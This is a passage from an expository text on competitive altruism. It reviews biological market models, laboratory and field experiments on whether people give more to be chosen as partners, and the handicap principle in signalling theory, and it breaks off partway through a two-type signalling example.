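People have a reason to outdo one another only when the reward for giving depends on what others give, as when the villager's neighbours have room for just one more person in their next venture. Biologists have modelled this kind of competition since the early 1990s. Their models show when rivalry raises giving, where it stops and who benefits. The experiments on publicity could not settle these questions.

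### Biological markets

Noë and Hammerstein (1994), in *Biological markets*, compared cooperation between organisms to trade. In a biological market, individuals exchange goods or services, choose whom to exchange with, and cannot take what they want by force. Supply and demand determine how much each side gives for what it receives. Members of the scarcer side can choose among partners, while members of the other side have to compete by offering more. Most earlier models of cooperation paired two individuals and focused on how each could stop the other from cheating, so nobody had to compete to be chosen.

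Noë and Hammerstein used an imaginary snake and bird to show how much a third individual matters. The snake guards a nest in the desert, and a bird that lays her eggs in the same nest shades it with her tail. Two of the snake's eggs survive without a bird, four with a short-tailed bird and six with a long-tailed one. A bird that gets the place would lay six eggs, but a short tail reduces that number by one and a long tail by three. A bird that the snake turns away bears the same loss from her tail and gets nothing in return.

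If only one bird applies, she can grow a short tail and the snake will still accept her, because four eggs are better than two. If two birds apply for the place, the snake takes the one with the longer tail, or picks at random if their tails match. The table shows the average number of eggs one bird gains or loses.

| Her tail | Other bird's tail is short | Other bird's tail is long |
|---|---|---|
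| Short | 2 | −1 |
| Long | 3 | 0 |

A long tail is better for her in both columns, so both birds grow one and average no eggs, although they would have averaged two with short tails. The snake gets six eggs instead of four. The dilemma resembles the one in the public goods game, except that here the more generous choice is the one that benefits the individual and hurts her rival.

Real animals also adjust their offers and demands to the market. Male scorpionflies offer females dead insects in exchange for mating. Noë and Hammerstein report that females reject small insects when many males have food to offer, but accept any insect when few do. Hammerstein and Noë report that male long-tailed macaques, which groom females before mating, groom them for longer when more adult males are nearby. *Market forces influence helping behaviour in cooperatively breeding paper wasps* (Grinsted and Field,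 2017) describes an experiment on subordinate wasps, which help a dominant breeder in return for membership of her group. When the researchers gave subordinates more nesting sites and potential partners elsewhere, the subordinates put less effort into foraging, as expected if dominants now had to compete for helpers.

A surplus of candidates is not always enough to make them offer more. In another of Noë and Hammerstein's models, choosers meet candidates one at a time, and searching for another is a substantial burden. A market in which candidates offer little and choosers accept anything can then remain stable even when candidates far outnumber choosers.

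### Barclay's model

In the snake's market, one side chooses and the other competes, but people looking for allies usually do both. The psychologist Pat Barclay published a model of a market where everyone does both in 2011, and Wild and Cojocaru restated and revised it in *Runaway Competition* (2016). Everyone in the model helps others and gives more attention to those who help more. That attention determines who receives their help, so people compete for each other's help by giving.

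Suppose that there are N individuals. One of them gives an amount h, and each of the others gives H. The help that this individual receives, r, is

r = (N − 1) × H × h^z / (h^z + (N − 2) × H^z)

Each individual can receive help from N − 1 others and competes with N − 2 rivals for the help of each one. The exponent z measures how strongly people favour the most generous. If z is 0, everyone receives the same amount of help, whatever they give. If z is 1, they receive help in proportion to what they give. As z grows towards infinity, the most generous individual receives all the help. Barclay adapted this rule from research on animal learning, which found that animals divide their efforts between food sources roughly in proportion to what each source yields.

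In a market of five people where four each give 1 unit, the fifth receives 1 unit if they also give 1. If they give 2, they receive 1.6 units when z is 1, about 2.3 when z is 2 and about 2.9 when z is 3. They would receive less for the same gift if the others gave more.

The individual's payoff, W, is the benefit of the help received minus the cost of the help given:

W = m × r / (m × x + r) − h

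Here m is the maximum benefit that help can bring, and x determines how quickly extra help loses its value. An individual gets half the maximum benefit when r equals m × x, so when x is low, a little help brings much of the possible benefit. Cojocaru and Wild (2014) give the example of an animal that can learn a skill by watching another perform it once.

Barclay also allowed for help given at no loss to the giver, as when a tree shades the animals beneath it. If everyone provides an amount k of such help, h + k replaces h and H + k replaces H in the formula for help received, but each individual's loss from helping still depends only on h. Below, k is zero unless stated otherwise.

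To find out where competition stops, suppose that everyone gives the same amount and therefore receives the same amount. One individual then considers giving slightly more. Each extra unit given attracts z × (N − 2)/(N − 1) units of help, and each extra unit received is worth m²x/(mx + h)². The individual has no reason to change when the product of the two is 1, which happens when everyone gives

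h* = m × [√(x × z × (N − 2)/(N − 1)) − x]

If this comes out negative, nobody gives anything.

According to the formula, people give more when z is higher, meaning that their audience is more discriminating. They also give more in a larger market, but only slightly more once the market is large, because (N − 2)/(N − 1) can never exceed 1. Cojocaru and Wild computed the equilibrium numerically for m = 10, x = 0.4 and z = 1. Each individual gave 1.963 in a market of 10, 2.260 in a market of 50 and 2.293 in a market of 100. The formula gives the same figures, and its limit is 2.325, so people in a market of a million would give only about 0.03 more than people in a market of 100.

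### Wild and Cojocaru's correction

Barclay concluded that helping increases with the size of the market. Wild and Cojocaru objected that helping does not increase indefinitely, and that his formula for the equilibrium was wrong because it described a single mutant among many identical individuals. They instead divided the market into two types. Within each type, all members give the same amount and change it together.

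With two equally common types, a large market, m = 1 and no costless help, each individual gives

h* = √(x(z + 1)/2) − x

If x = 0.5 and z = 1, each individual gives √0.5 − 0.5, or about 0.21, and receives the same amount. That help is worth 0.21/0.71, or about 0.29, so each nets about 0.09. If z rises to 3, each gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, more than twice as much as before. The help received is worth 0.5/1 = 0.5, which equals the amount given, so each nets nothing.

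The two formulas differ because they rest on different assumptions about who gives more. In a large market, a lone individual who gives an extra unit of help attracts z units in return. When half the market gives an extra unit, each member of that half attracts only (1 + z)/2 units, because half of their rivals are giving more too. The table applies both assumptions to the same market, with x = 0.5 and m = 1.

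| z | One individual moves: each gives | Net payoff | Half the market moves: each gives | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.72 | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0 |

Giving rises with N and then levels off under either assumption, so this difference does not explain the dispute over market size. Barclay's claim that helping increases with the size of the market is therefore correct for his set-up, and so is Wild and Cojocaru's claim that the increase has a limit.

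The assumption matters much more for the effect of z. If one individual moves alone, competition uses up all the profit when z reaches 1/x, which is 2 in this example. If half the market moves, this happens when z reaches 2/x − 1, which is 3. There are two reasons to prefer the columns for one individual, where competition is fiercer. Biologists usually test whether a trait is stable by asking whether a rare mutant could do better, and people generally decide for themselves how much to give. However, the bottom row of those columns is not an equilibrium, because anyone losing 0.13 can stop giving and get 0.

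Both assumptions give the same result at z = 1, which is also the best that everyone could achieve by agreement. An extra unit of help gives other people more help to compete for, but it also draws attention away from them. At z = 1 these effects cancel out. Above 1, the loss of attention is larger, so each person's extra giving harms the rest on balance and everyone gives too much. People would therefore benefit if their rivals gave less. Barclay's *Strategies for cooperation in biological markets, especially for humans* (2013) predicts that people will sometimes attack or suppress others' helpfulness for a similar reason, which is that observers judge a person's generosity relative to that of rivals.

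### Givers who drop out

Wild and Cojocaru simulated markets in which each type changed its giving in small steps and kept any change that raised its payoff. With two equally common types and z = 1, both types always ended up giving the same amount. When z was above 1, the outcome depended on their starting offers. If the offers were similar, the two types competed and both gave more. If the offers were far apart, the less generous type stopped giving. At higher values of z, competition lowered payoffs more but was less common.

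After one type stopped giving, the other settled at 0.21 in the example above, the amount that is best for everyone. When individuals could also switch types, those who gave nothing eventually disappeared, and everyone in the market gave 0.21. This outcome depends on all members of a type acting together. If z is 3 and everyone gives 0.21, an individual who gives a little more attracts about three units of help for each extra unit given, so the competition starts again.

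Wild and Cojocaru also simulated 200 individuals who each set their own level of giving. As z rose, more of them gave nothing, while those still competing gave more and eventually did so at a loss. They may have continued because they could change their giving only in small steps. Someone giving 0.72 in the bottom row of the table would do worse by giving slightly less but better by giving nothing. People can quit in one go, so they are less likely to get stuck giving at a loss, unless they keep giving out of habit or pride.

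Giving can also fail to start. In a population where nobody helps, the first helper gives something up and gets nothing back. Wild and Cojocaru found that at least two individuals have to start helping at the same time. Help that others already provide at no loss to themselves solves this problem, as Barclay had argued, because the first active helper can attract a larger share of it.

In Wild and Cojocaru's simulations with z above 1, a small amount of costless help also kept everyone competing. When the amount was only just enough to do this, they still made a loss, and competing became profitable only with more costless help. At equilibrium, each unit of costless help replaces one unit of active help. In the example with z = 1, if everyone provided 0.05 units of costless help, they would actively give about 0.16 instead of 0.21.

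### What else stops escalation

Geoffroy, Baumard and André (2019), in *Why cooperation is not running away*, reached a similar result with a different model, in which individuals form pairs and can leave a partner to look for a better one. When individuals lose nothing by changing partners, cooperation rises until they give up as much as they gain from it, leaving them no better off than if they had never cooperated.

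They then let individuals adjust how choosy they were according to how cooperative they were themselves. Under this rule, escalation stopped at the level that was best for both partners. In Barclay's model, for example, two partners who each give 0.21 net 0.09, and two who each give 0.5 net nothing. If generous individuals accept only partners as generous as themselves, someone who raises their giving from 0.21 to 0.5 gets a more generous partner but is worse off. People then compete to form the most profitable partnership and have no reason to give more than that requires.

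The review published with the paper describes two more limits on partner choice, both of which were in an earlier model by John McNamara and colleagues. Individuals may die while searching for a new partner, which makes it risky to leave their current one. The available partners are also less cooperative than the population as a whole, because cooperative individuals spend more of their time in partnerships. Anyone who leaves an adequate partner therefore has to choose from those whom others have left or rejected.

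Researchers disagree about which outcome better describes people. Geoffroy and colleagues think theirs could explain why considerations of social efficiency often seem to limit human cooperation. Baumard and others had earlier made a related argument, that partner choice leads people towards fairness and mutual benefit. Roberts (2013) had replied in *Competitive morality* that mutual benefit explains only part of morality, and that people also invest strategically in making themselves desirable as partners. The models cannot settle the disagreement, because each outcome follows from a different assumption about how people choose. Giving more always attracts better partners if the most generous people will accept anyone, but it soon stops being worthwhile if they insist on equally generous partners.

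Partner choice may also have little effect because there are few ventures to join. Ecoffet, Bredeche and André (2021), in *Nothing better to do?*, simulated 100 individuals who moved between patches of food and could share each patch with others. Without partner choice, natural selection would favour an investment of 5 in cooperation, while an investment of 10 would be best for the group. When the ideal number of individuals on a patch was two, partner choice raised cooperation only if there were at least 50 patches. With fewer, the patches were already too crowded, and nobody gained by attracting more partners.

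Cooperation did not evolve when the ideal number of individuals on a patch was three or more. Each individual then had little effect on the patch's average cooperation, so a generous one did little to make the patch more attractive. This does not rule out competitive altruism in large groups, because the individuals choosing a patch could see only its average level of cooperation. In a village where people know who did the work, a generous person can attract partners even if the group as a whole is not very cooperative. The simulation is closer to a public goods game in which players see only their group's total, so giving more does little to attract partners.

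### Help that nobody sees

Partner choice can also make people less helpful. If you can easily replace a partner, you lose less when they come to harm, so you have less reason to protect them. Barclay (2025) modeled this effect together with that of reputation in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*.

Two partners help each other in repeated rounds, each giving up c per round to provide the other with b. The partnership continues after any round with probability w, so a cooperative partner is worth V = (b − c)/(1 − w) in total. Suppose one partner runs into trouble, such as injury or bankruptcy. The other can give up a, once, to increase by Δw the chance that the partner remains available. If the partnership is lost anyway, a third individual takes the partner's place with probability f, so f measures how easy it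 is to find a replacement.

If nobody will find out about the help, it pays when

(1 − f) × Δw × V > a

The left side falls as f rises. When a replacement is certain, secretly saving a partner is worth nothing.

If others are watching, a refusal may cost more than the current partner. Let d be the probability that both the partner and the third individual treat a refusal as a betrayal and stop cooperating. Helping then pays when

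[(1 − f) × Δw + d × (w + (1 − w) × f)] × V > a

The added term is what a person could lose through a bad reputation. It grows with f because an available third individual is also a potential partner, whose good opinion is valuable. Partner choice therefore increases observed help when d is greater than Δw/(1 − w) and reduces it when d is smaller.

For example, suppose b is 3, c is 1 and w is 0.8, so that a cooperative partner is worth 10. Suppose also that helping halves the risk of losing the partner, from 0.2 to 0.1. The table shows the most it would be worth giving up to help.

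| Chance of a replacement | Unobserved | Observed, refusal always counts as betrayal | Observed, refusal counts as betrayal one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

Being observed raises the value of helping in every row, but being able to replace a partner raises it only when observers judge refusals harshly enough (d above 0.5 in this example). The increase in the third column is also small, from 9 to 10. The main reason to help in public is to keep the current partner's cooperation, which matters even when no other partner is available.

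The model has only one potential replacement partner, whom people try to impress rather than outdo. It therefore supports the weak form of competitive altruism, in which people give more when their reputation is at stake, but is not evidence for or against escalation, in which people try to give more than their rivals. Barclay notes that more observers would strengthen the incentive to appear cooperative. He also treats all cooperative partners as equally valuable, but a partner who is much better than the alternatives is hard to replace however many other people are available, and is still worth helping in secret.

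*Repeated games with partner choice* models players who can leave a partner and find another. The option to leave raised average cooperation, even though it let players escape retaliation. Barclay's result is consistent with this, because the unobserved help he studied is separate from the ordinary exchange between partners. But his result means that a rise in visible cooperation can hide a fall in private help.

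Barclay predicts that in societies where it is easy to change friends and associates, people will cooperate more when others can see it but help each other less in secret. As tentative support, he cites a survey of Americans and Japanese in which people with more freedom to change relationships trusted others more in general but were no more intimate with their friends. The survey didn't measure secret help, which is hard to study outside the laboratory. In experiments by Pleasant and Barclay, people were less willing to save a partner anonymously when a good alternative partner was available.

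## Experiments in which givers can be chosen as partners

The market models predict that people will give more when potential partners can choose between them than when those partners only know what they gave. Testing this takes at least three versions of a game. In the first, nobody learns what a player gave. In the second, a later partner learns it but cannot choose whom to play with. In the third, the partner learns it and then chooses. The effect of choice is how much more people give in the third version than in the second.

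### Competing for trust

In *Trustworthiness and competitive altruism can also solve the "tragedy of the commons"*, Barclay (2004) looked for competitive altruism in people. He recruited 120 participants at McMaster University in Canada and divided them into 30 groups of four. Each group played five rounds of a public goods game with 10 lab dollars per player and a multiplier of 1.6. Players used pseudonyms, and in every round the experimenter wrote each player's contribution on a blackboard beside that player's pseudonym.

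In the trust game that followed, each player had 30 lab dollars and could send some to others in the group. The experimenter tripled whatever a player sent, and the recipient decided how much to return. The sender therefore profited only if the recipient returned more than a third of the tripled sum.

Barclay assigned ten groups to each of three conditions:

- No reputation: players knew that another game would follow, but not what it was.
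- Reputation: players knew that they would play the trust game with each of the other three, and could send up to 10 lab dollars to each.
- Competition: players knew that they would each choose a single partner for the trust game, and could send that partner up to 30.

Under competition, a player could attract as much as 90 lab dollars from the others, or nothing. In the reputation condition, the maximum was 30. All three conditions used the blackboard, so players in the first group were as visible as the rest, but they did not know what a good reputation would be worth.

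Contributions tended to fall in the no-reputation condition and to rise slightly in the reputation and competition conditions. These last two did not differ overall. They differed only in the fifth round, when contributions fell by an average of $3.20 per group in the reputation condition and rose by $1.28 in the competition condition. The difference between these changes was about 11% of the $40 maximum a group could give in a round.

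Barclay had a good reason to examine the last round, where contributions usually drop. The gap also remained when he allowed for differences in the fourth round. Still, the finding rests on one round in 20 groups, and the rise of $1.28 was smaller than its standard error. Competition seems to have prevented a final drop in contributions, but it didn't lead players to keep trying to outgive each other.

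In the trust game, players who had contributed more received more, with a correlation of .72 in the reputation condition and .53 under competition. In the reputation condition, the top contributor received more than the two lowest. Under competition, where coming first should have mattered most, the lowest contributor received less than the other three, but the top contributor had no advantage over the two in the middle. Players were rewarding one another for not contributing the least, which gives nobody a reason to contribute more than the top contributor.

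Barclay suggests that choosers may have been suspicious of generosity under competition, because players then had the most to gain from faking it and choosers had the most to lose, being unable to spread their money over several people. He also thinks his design may have discouraged competition. Each player could trust only one other, so anyone who expected to come second or third may have seen little point in trying. The players in the middle did as well as the leader, but nobody could have known that while contributing.

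It would have been reasonable to doubt that large contributors were more trustworthy, because players' contributions to the public good did not significantly predict what share of the money they were willing to return in the trust game. The only significant predictor was how much they had sent to others in that game.

Players may also have sent money to generous contributors as a reward, in which case indirect reciprocity would explain the result. Barclay gives several reasons to think they were investing. The top contributors received about half of the amount possible, whereas in other experiments people rewarded them with only a tenth or a fifth of what they could have given. Even the lowest contributors received something, although people normally punish low contributors when they can. And generous contributors sent no more than others in their group, although one would expect them to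 send more if they were the kind of people who reward good conduct.

In an earlier experiment by Clark, participants could give money to the most generous member of their group, but this opportunity hardly raised contributions. This may be because they had nothing to gain from giving the money, whereas the participants who chose partners in Barclay's experiment could profit from choosing well.

### Seen or choosable

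Barclay and Willer tested whether people give more when others know what they gave or when others can also choose them as partners. Two players could each give up to 10 dollars in a cooperative game, and the experimenters doubled the gifts. A third person then played with one of the two, who was either selected at random without the third person knowing the gifts, selected at random with the third person knowing them, or chosen by the third person, who knew them. *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* reports that players gave more when the third person could choose, but not when that person only knew the gifts. Third persons also chose the more generous players more often.

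With only two candidates, however, being the most generous is the same as not being the least generous. The experiment shows that candidates benefited from giving more than the other player, but not whether they were trying to come first or to avoid coming last.

Sylwester's doctoral thesis, *The Role of Reputations in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (2010), made a similar comparison with groups of four. She and Roberts published the comparison the same year. Sixty people played four rounds of a public goods game in which givers got back 50p for each lab pound they gave. Before each round, they learned what would happen to the information about their contribution in a second stage, played in pairs.

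| What later partners could do | Median contribution out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Learn nothing | 2.5 |
| See the contribution but not choose | 5 |
| See the contribution and choose | 6 |
| See the contribution and choose, for a more valuable game | 5 |

Being seen doubled the median contribution, and the possibility of being chosen as a partner added another pound. Both increases were statistically significant, but being seen clearly had the larger effect. Players learned nothing about one another's contributions until all four rounds were over, so conditional cooperation cannot explain these increases, although it could explain those in Hardy and Van Vugt's first study. However, each player went through every condition in turn, and may have guessed what the experimenter was varying and responded accordingly.

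The bottom row shows that, surprisingly, players gave no more in the more valuable game than in the ordinary one, even though a partner's contribution was worth four times as much and they had more reason to compete for a good partner. Sylwester attributes this to the way she paid them. The highest earner in each group received £20 and the others received nothing, so earning more lab pounds helped a player only if it put them ahead of the other three.

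The same payment rule also makes the rest of the table harder to interpret. Each pound given in the first stage cost the giver 50p and earned each of the others 50p, so it put the giver a pound behind each rival. Players still gave more when partners could be chosen, which is impressive given this disadvantage. But the rule also made the whole experiment a contest, which may have encouraged people to think about outdoing one another.

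### Whether generosity paid for itself

Sylwester's second study removed the prize and paid 40 new players according to their earnings. Later partners could always see contributions and choose, and only the second game varied, between the ordinary version and the more valuable one. The median contribution was 6 in ordinary rounds and 7 in the more valuable ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

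In all four rounds, the more generous players were, the more people chose them as partners, with correlations between .34 and .73. Two players formed a pair by choice only if they chose each other. Otherwise Sylwester assigned them partners arbitrarily. Players who got the partner they wanted had contributed more, relative to the rest of their group, than players who did not.

They also received more from their partners. On average, each extra pound a player gave in the first stage went with an extra 59p from the partner in ordinary games and 57p in the more valuable ones. Because the experimenter multiplied the pot and split it between two players, a partner's pound was worth £1 to the player in an ordinary game and £4 in a more valuable one. The expected returns on an extra pound of generosity were therefore:

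- ordinary game: 0.59 × £1 = £0.59, at a cost of £0.50
- more valuable game: 0.57 × £4 = £2.28, at a cost of £0.50

Sylwester describes this as the first evidence that people can profit from a reputation built this way. The profit in the more valuable game is convincing, but in the ordinary game it is only 9p per pound. With 40 players, the margin of error on the 59p is roughly 25p either way, so generous players in the ordinary game may have broken even or lost a little.

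The result also depends on partners having no reason to cheat. In Sylwester's ordinary second-stage game, each pound contributed returned exactly a pound to the contributor, so holding back gained nothing, and in the more valuable game it returned £4, so holding back meant earning less. In Barclay and Willer's game, partners could gain by holding back. According to Sylwester, the generous players in that game won more partners but no other advantage, because partner choice did not produce high cooperation within the new pairs. Barclay and Willer suggested that high cooperation would require repeated interactions, since a player in a single game can build a good reputation and then exploit whoever believes it. They concluded that people sometimes fake generosity, and found that choosers were more sceptical of generosity when a false reputation could bring large benefits.

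### Poorer givers and richer rivals

In another of Sylwester's experiments, 60 students received different amounts to play with. They all knew the others would see their contributions, and they all expected to choose partners for a later game.

| Endowment | Average contribution | Share of endowment |
|---|---|---|
| £10 | £6.63 | 66% |
| £15 | £6.81 | 45% |
| £20 | £10.31 | 52% |

The poorest students gave about as much as those with 50% more money. In earlier experiments where players stayed anonymous, rich and poor had given similar shares of their money. Sylwester suggests that the poorest person in a group may feel a particular pressure not to look like the least cooperative one, which would again be a wish to avoid last place. Alternatively, she suggests, the poorest had the most to gain from a profitable partnership later. Her experiment had no anonymous condition, so the contrast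 with earlier work is only suggestive.

Sylwester then asked the students to choose between pairs of players whose endowments and contributions they could see. When both players had given the same amount, between 70% and 78% of the students preferred the poorer one, who had given up a larger share. When both had given the same share, the students had no clear preference until the share reached 80%, and then they preferred the richer player. If choosers generally judge this way, a rich person cannot become the preferred partner just by giving slightly more than a poor one. The students also thought the poorer player was more trustworthy and moral when the two had given the same amount, but 77% picked the richer one as the more intelligent.

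### Choice or reciprocity

Sylwester and Roberts (2013), in *Reputation-based partner choice is an effective alternative to indirect reciprocity*, asked whether partner choice could raise contributions again after they had declined. Sylwester's thesis describes the experiment in full. Twenty groups of four first played five rounds of an ordinary public goods game, during which the average contribution fell from 5.45 to 2.95 out of 10. The groups then alternated further rounds of this game with one of two other games, and later with the second of the two.

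In the one-way game, players could give money to an assigned person who could never give to them. Experimenters usually study indirect reciprocity this way. In the two-way game, players chose partners, and partners could give to each other. Every player could see everyone's decisions and earnings throughout.

Players contributed more to the public good when they expected the two-way game, with partner choice, than when they expected the one-way game, with indirect reciprocity. Contributions before the two-way game were about as high as the average for the opening five rounds, while those before the one-way game stayed well below that average. High contributors were also more likely than low contributors to get the partner they wanted (18 of 31, against 14 of 49).

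Sylwester and Roberts conclude that partner choice sustains cooperation better than indirect reciprocity. But the two games also differed in a way that matters just as much, because a partner could give something back only in the two-way game. Players gave their partners more than twice as much in that game as in the one-way game (4.57 against 2.07 when partnerships lasted a single round). The prospect of direct exchange might have raised contributions even if the experimenters had assigned the partners. To test this, they would have needed a two-way game without partner choice.

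The order of the games also mattered. When partnerships lasted one round and the one-way game came first, people contributed no more before the two-way game than before the one-way game. Sylwester thinks cooperation may have fallen too far by then for a brief partnership to restore it.

Players soon began to choose partners based on direct experience as well as reputation from the public goods game. In the one-round condition, half of the players wanted to stay with the person they had just played with, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who stayed had generally received more from that partner than those who left.

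### An experiment that found no extra giving

Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022), in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, ran a much larger test online and failed to replicate the earlier result. Because Barclay was one of the experimenters, the failure is hard to attribute to hostility toward the original finding.

In the experiment, one person first divided 50 cents with a passive recipient, either equally or by keeping 45 cents. An onlooker with 50 cents of their own could respond to an unfair division. Some onlookers could pay to reduce the unfair person's earnings (third-party punishment) and others to compensate the recipient, with each cent spent taking away or adding one cent. A newcomer with 30 cents to send then played a trust game with one of two onlookers. As in Barclay and Willer's study, the newcomer did not know what the onlookers had spent, knew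 but was assigned one at random, or knew and chose between them.

Compared with when their decisions stayed private, the 902 onlookers spent an estimated 5 cents more when the newcomer would know what they had decided, and 8 cents more when the newcomer would also choose a partner. The 3-cent difference between these two conditions was not statistically significant (p = .19). This held for both helping and punishment.

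The lack of extra giving is striking because newcomers did reward generosity. When the two onlookers had spent different amounts on helping, newcomers chose the more generous one 63 times out of 65. When the onlookers had spent different amounts on punishment, newcomers chose the bigger spender 36 times out of 56. Batistoni and colleagues suggest that punishment is a more ambiguous signal because spite may lead people to punish but would lead few to help.

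Batistoni and colleagues attribute the result to what the chosen person stood to gain. They argue that a chosen player in the earlier experiments received new money to play with, whereas in theirs a newcomer might choose an onlooker and then send nothing. Onlookers who planned to return a fair share may also have expected little profit.

The averages suggest the prize was worth having. Newcomers sent about 18 cents, which tripled to 54, and onlookers returned about a third of that, keeping about 36. An onlooker who spent more on helping than a rival did raised their chance of being chosen from one half to almost certainty, a gain worth roughly 17 cents. But onlookers had to decide before they knew any of this, so the explanation may still be right about what they expected.

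It fits the earlier experiments only partly, as the table shows.

| Experiment | Second stage for a player nobody chose | Extra giving when partners could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Barclay | Could send money in the trust game but received none | Only in the last round |
| Barclay and Willer | No second game | Yes |
| Sylwester, first study | A game with an assigned partner and new money | Yes |
| Batistoni and colleagues | No second game | 3 cents, not statistically significant |

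Sylwester's players received new money in the second stage whether or not anyone chose them, so they were competing only for a better partner, and they still gave more. The use of a trust game distinguishes the experiments more consistently, because Barclay's first experiment also used one and also found little effect of competition. Four experiments are too few to be sure that the trust game is the reason.

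The results also conflict less than the word "replication" suggests. Three cents is 6% of an onlooker's endowment, and the extra pound in Sylwester's first study was 10%. By a rough calculation, the online data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to an increase of about 7 cents, which would be larger than the effect of being seen, so they rule out a large effect of choice but not a modest one. About a third of the onlookers failed at least one question about their incentives, but excluding them did not substantially change the result. Batistoni and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance, and their helpers compensated one victim of unfairness rather than contributing to a public good.

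Other researchers often treat the effect of partner choice as established, as *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* (2022) does, citing the earlier experiments. *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* adds some support, reporting more cooperation when players could be selected. *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism* also describes an experiment by Herrmann and colleagues in which eight-year-olds, but not five-year-olds, shared more when they knew that it might get them selected to play again. The evidence that choosers prefer generous partners is stronger than the evidence that givers compete to be chosen. The review *(Mis)perceiving cooperativeness* reports a strong preference for partners who have cooperated before, and adds that people who donate to charity are often more cooperative later.

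### Rival donors outside the laboratory

Raihani and Smith (2015), in *Competitive helping in online giving*, looked for competition between donors on online fundraising pages, where they can see what others have given. Men competed with earlier male donors when the fundraiser was an attractive woman, but not when the fundraiser was a man or a less attractive woman.

This evidence is closer to the strong form of competitive altruism than most of the laboratory evidence, because the men were responding to rivals. An earlier donation might also guide a man on how much is appropriate to give, though that guidance would be the same whoever was raising the money. Nobody assigned donors to fundraisers at random, so the friends and admirers who visited attractive women's pages may have differed from the men who visited other pages. The gift also helped the fundraiser directly, so a donor could have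 been doing her a favour as well as displaying his generosity.

The finding may not apply to public goods. *Sexual Selection of Human Cooperative Behaviour* reports an experiment in rural Senegal in which men gave more to a charity for children when young women were watching, but the sex of the observers did not affect their contributions to a public good. Contributions to the two causes were uncorrelated, and neither changed how attractive the observers found the giver.

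It is also unclear whether women compete in the same way. Fisher and colleagues describe the evidence on women as mixed and note that much of the research has focused on men. But women made up 48 of the 60 players in Sylwester's first study and 77 of the 120 in Barclay's. If partner choice did raise giving in those experiments, competition for partners in a cooperative task is not limited to men trying to impress women.

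*Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism* reports an experiment in which two chimpanzees each offered a share of eight grapes to a third, who could accept only one offer. The probability that a proposer's last offer in a session exceeded its first was .57 with a rival and .37 without one, although average offers were no higher with a rival. By the final session, proposers whose previous offer had failed also outbid rivals' low offers more often than chance would predict. However, the grapes went directly to the chimpanzee choosing between the offers, so proposers did not have to build a reputation by helping anyone else. They were bidding for a deal, a possibility the researchers acknowledge.

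## The handicap principle and what keeps a signal honest

People who choose partners by their generosity risk choosing someone who is faking it. Biologists face a similar puzzle with animal displays. If a male wins mates by looking strong, weak males should try to look strong too. If they all succeeded, females would learn nothing from the display and would do better to ignore it, and males would have no reason to keep it up. Yet in many species the display does distinguish strong males from weak ones. Biologists have argued since the 1970s about whether the burden of producing the display is what stops weak males from copying it.

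### Zahavi's test

Darwin argued that ornaments such as the peacock's tail evolved because females prefer males who have them, but he couldn't explain the preference. Ronald Fisher suggested in 1930 that such a preference can reinforce itself. Once most females like long tails, a female who picks a long-tailed male will have long-tailed sons, who will attract many mates. Tails can then keep getting longer over generations even if long-tailed males are no healthier than the rest.

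*Mate Selection* (Zahavi, 1975) rejected this explanation. Zahavi thought that females usually judge males by several characteristics, so a female who relied on an ornament unrelated to quality would end up with worse mates than females who ignored it. He proposed that ornaments such as the peacock's tail are useful to females because they make survival harder, so a male who survives with a large one has passed a test. He admitted that females would do better with equally good males without the ornament, and inferred that good males must be harder to identify without this test.

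The test works as a filter. Suppose that half of all males are strong, and that a long tail kills one in five strong males and four in five weak ones. Of the long-tailed males still alive, 80% are strong, so a female who picks one will probably get a strong mate. But her sons may inherit the tail as well as the strength, and John Maynard Smith, an early critic, objected that the tail might harm them more than the strength helped them. Richard Dawkins pointed out that, by the same logic, males should evolve to have only one leg and one eye. According to *The Handicap Principle*, the critical history by Dustin Penn and Szabolcs Számadó, three early mathematical models failed to support Zahavi's argument in this form.

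Zahavi had presented his examples as possibilities, not proof. In 1977 he proposed a different mechanism, in which males adjust their displays to their own condition. A weak peacock grows a smaller tail because a large one would harm him more than it would harm a strong male. Zahavi added that such a display might work even if it handicapped the male very little.

### Grafen's condition

Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, worked out mathematically when males would adjust their displays in this way. In his model, each male has a quality q that females cannot see. They observe his level of advertising, a, and use it to form an estimate, p, of his quality. The male's fitness, or expected reproductive success, depends on a, p and q. It falls when he advertises more and rises when females estimate his quality to be higher. Females do best when their estimates are correct.

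Let C be the fitness a male loses by advertising slightly more, and B the fitness he gains when females think slightly better of him. Grafen showed that an honest system can be stable if

C/B falls as q rises

A little more advertising must have a greater net benefit for a good male than for a poor one. This can happen because the extra advertising harms the good male less, because he gains more from a better reputation, or both.

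Grafen also argued the converse, that a stable signal must meet the condition. Females would stop paying attention to an uninformative signal, so a signal that lasts must be informative, and females will have learned to interpret it correctly. Better males must therefore advertise more. Each male stops when a little more advertising would no longer be worthwhile. Since better males stop at a higher level, extra advertising must be more worthwhile for them.

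In Grafen's example, a male who advertises at level a has a q^a chance of survival, where q is his chance at the lowest level, 1. Raising the level to 2 reduces a good male's chance from 0.8 to 0.64 and a poor male's from 0.2 to 0.04. Both lose 0.16, but that is a fifth of the good male's chance and four fifths of the poor male's. To make up for the loss, the good male needs 1.25 times as many mates and the poor male five times as many.

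Competition can lead even the best males to advertise so much that they greatly reduce their chance of survival. Suppose that the worst males start with a 0.2 chance of survival, and that the number of mates rises with the cube of perceived quality, which is roughly what happens if each female picks the best of four males. By Grafen's formula, males who start at 0.8 advertise until their chance has dropped to about 0.21. Those who start at 0.5 drop to about 0.09. The worst males advertise as little as possible and keep their 0.2. The best males survive hardly more often than the worst, but the survivors among them get 64 times as many mates as surviving males of the worst quality.

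### A two-type example

A simpler case shows why the difference between males matters more than the cost itself. Suppose males are either high or low quality, and being taken for high quality is worth 10 to either type. A signal of size s costs a high-quality male s and a low-quality male 2s.

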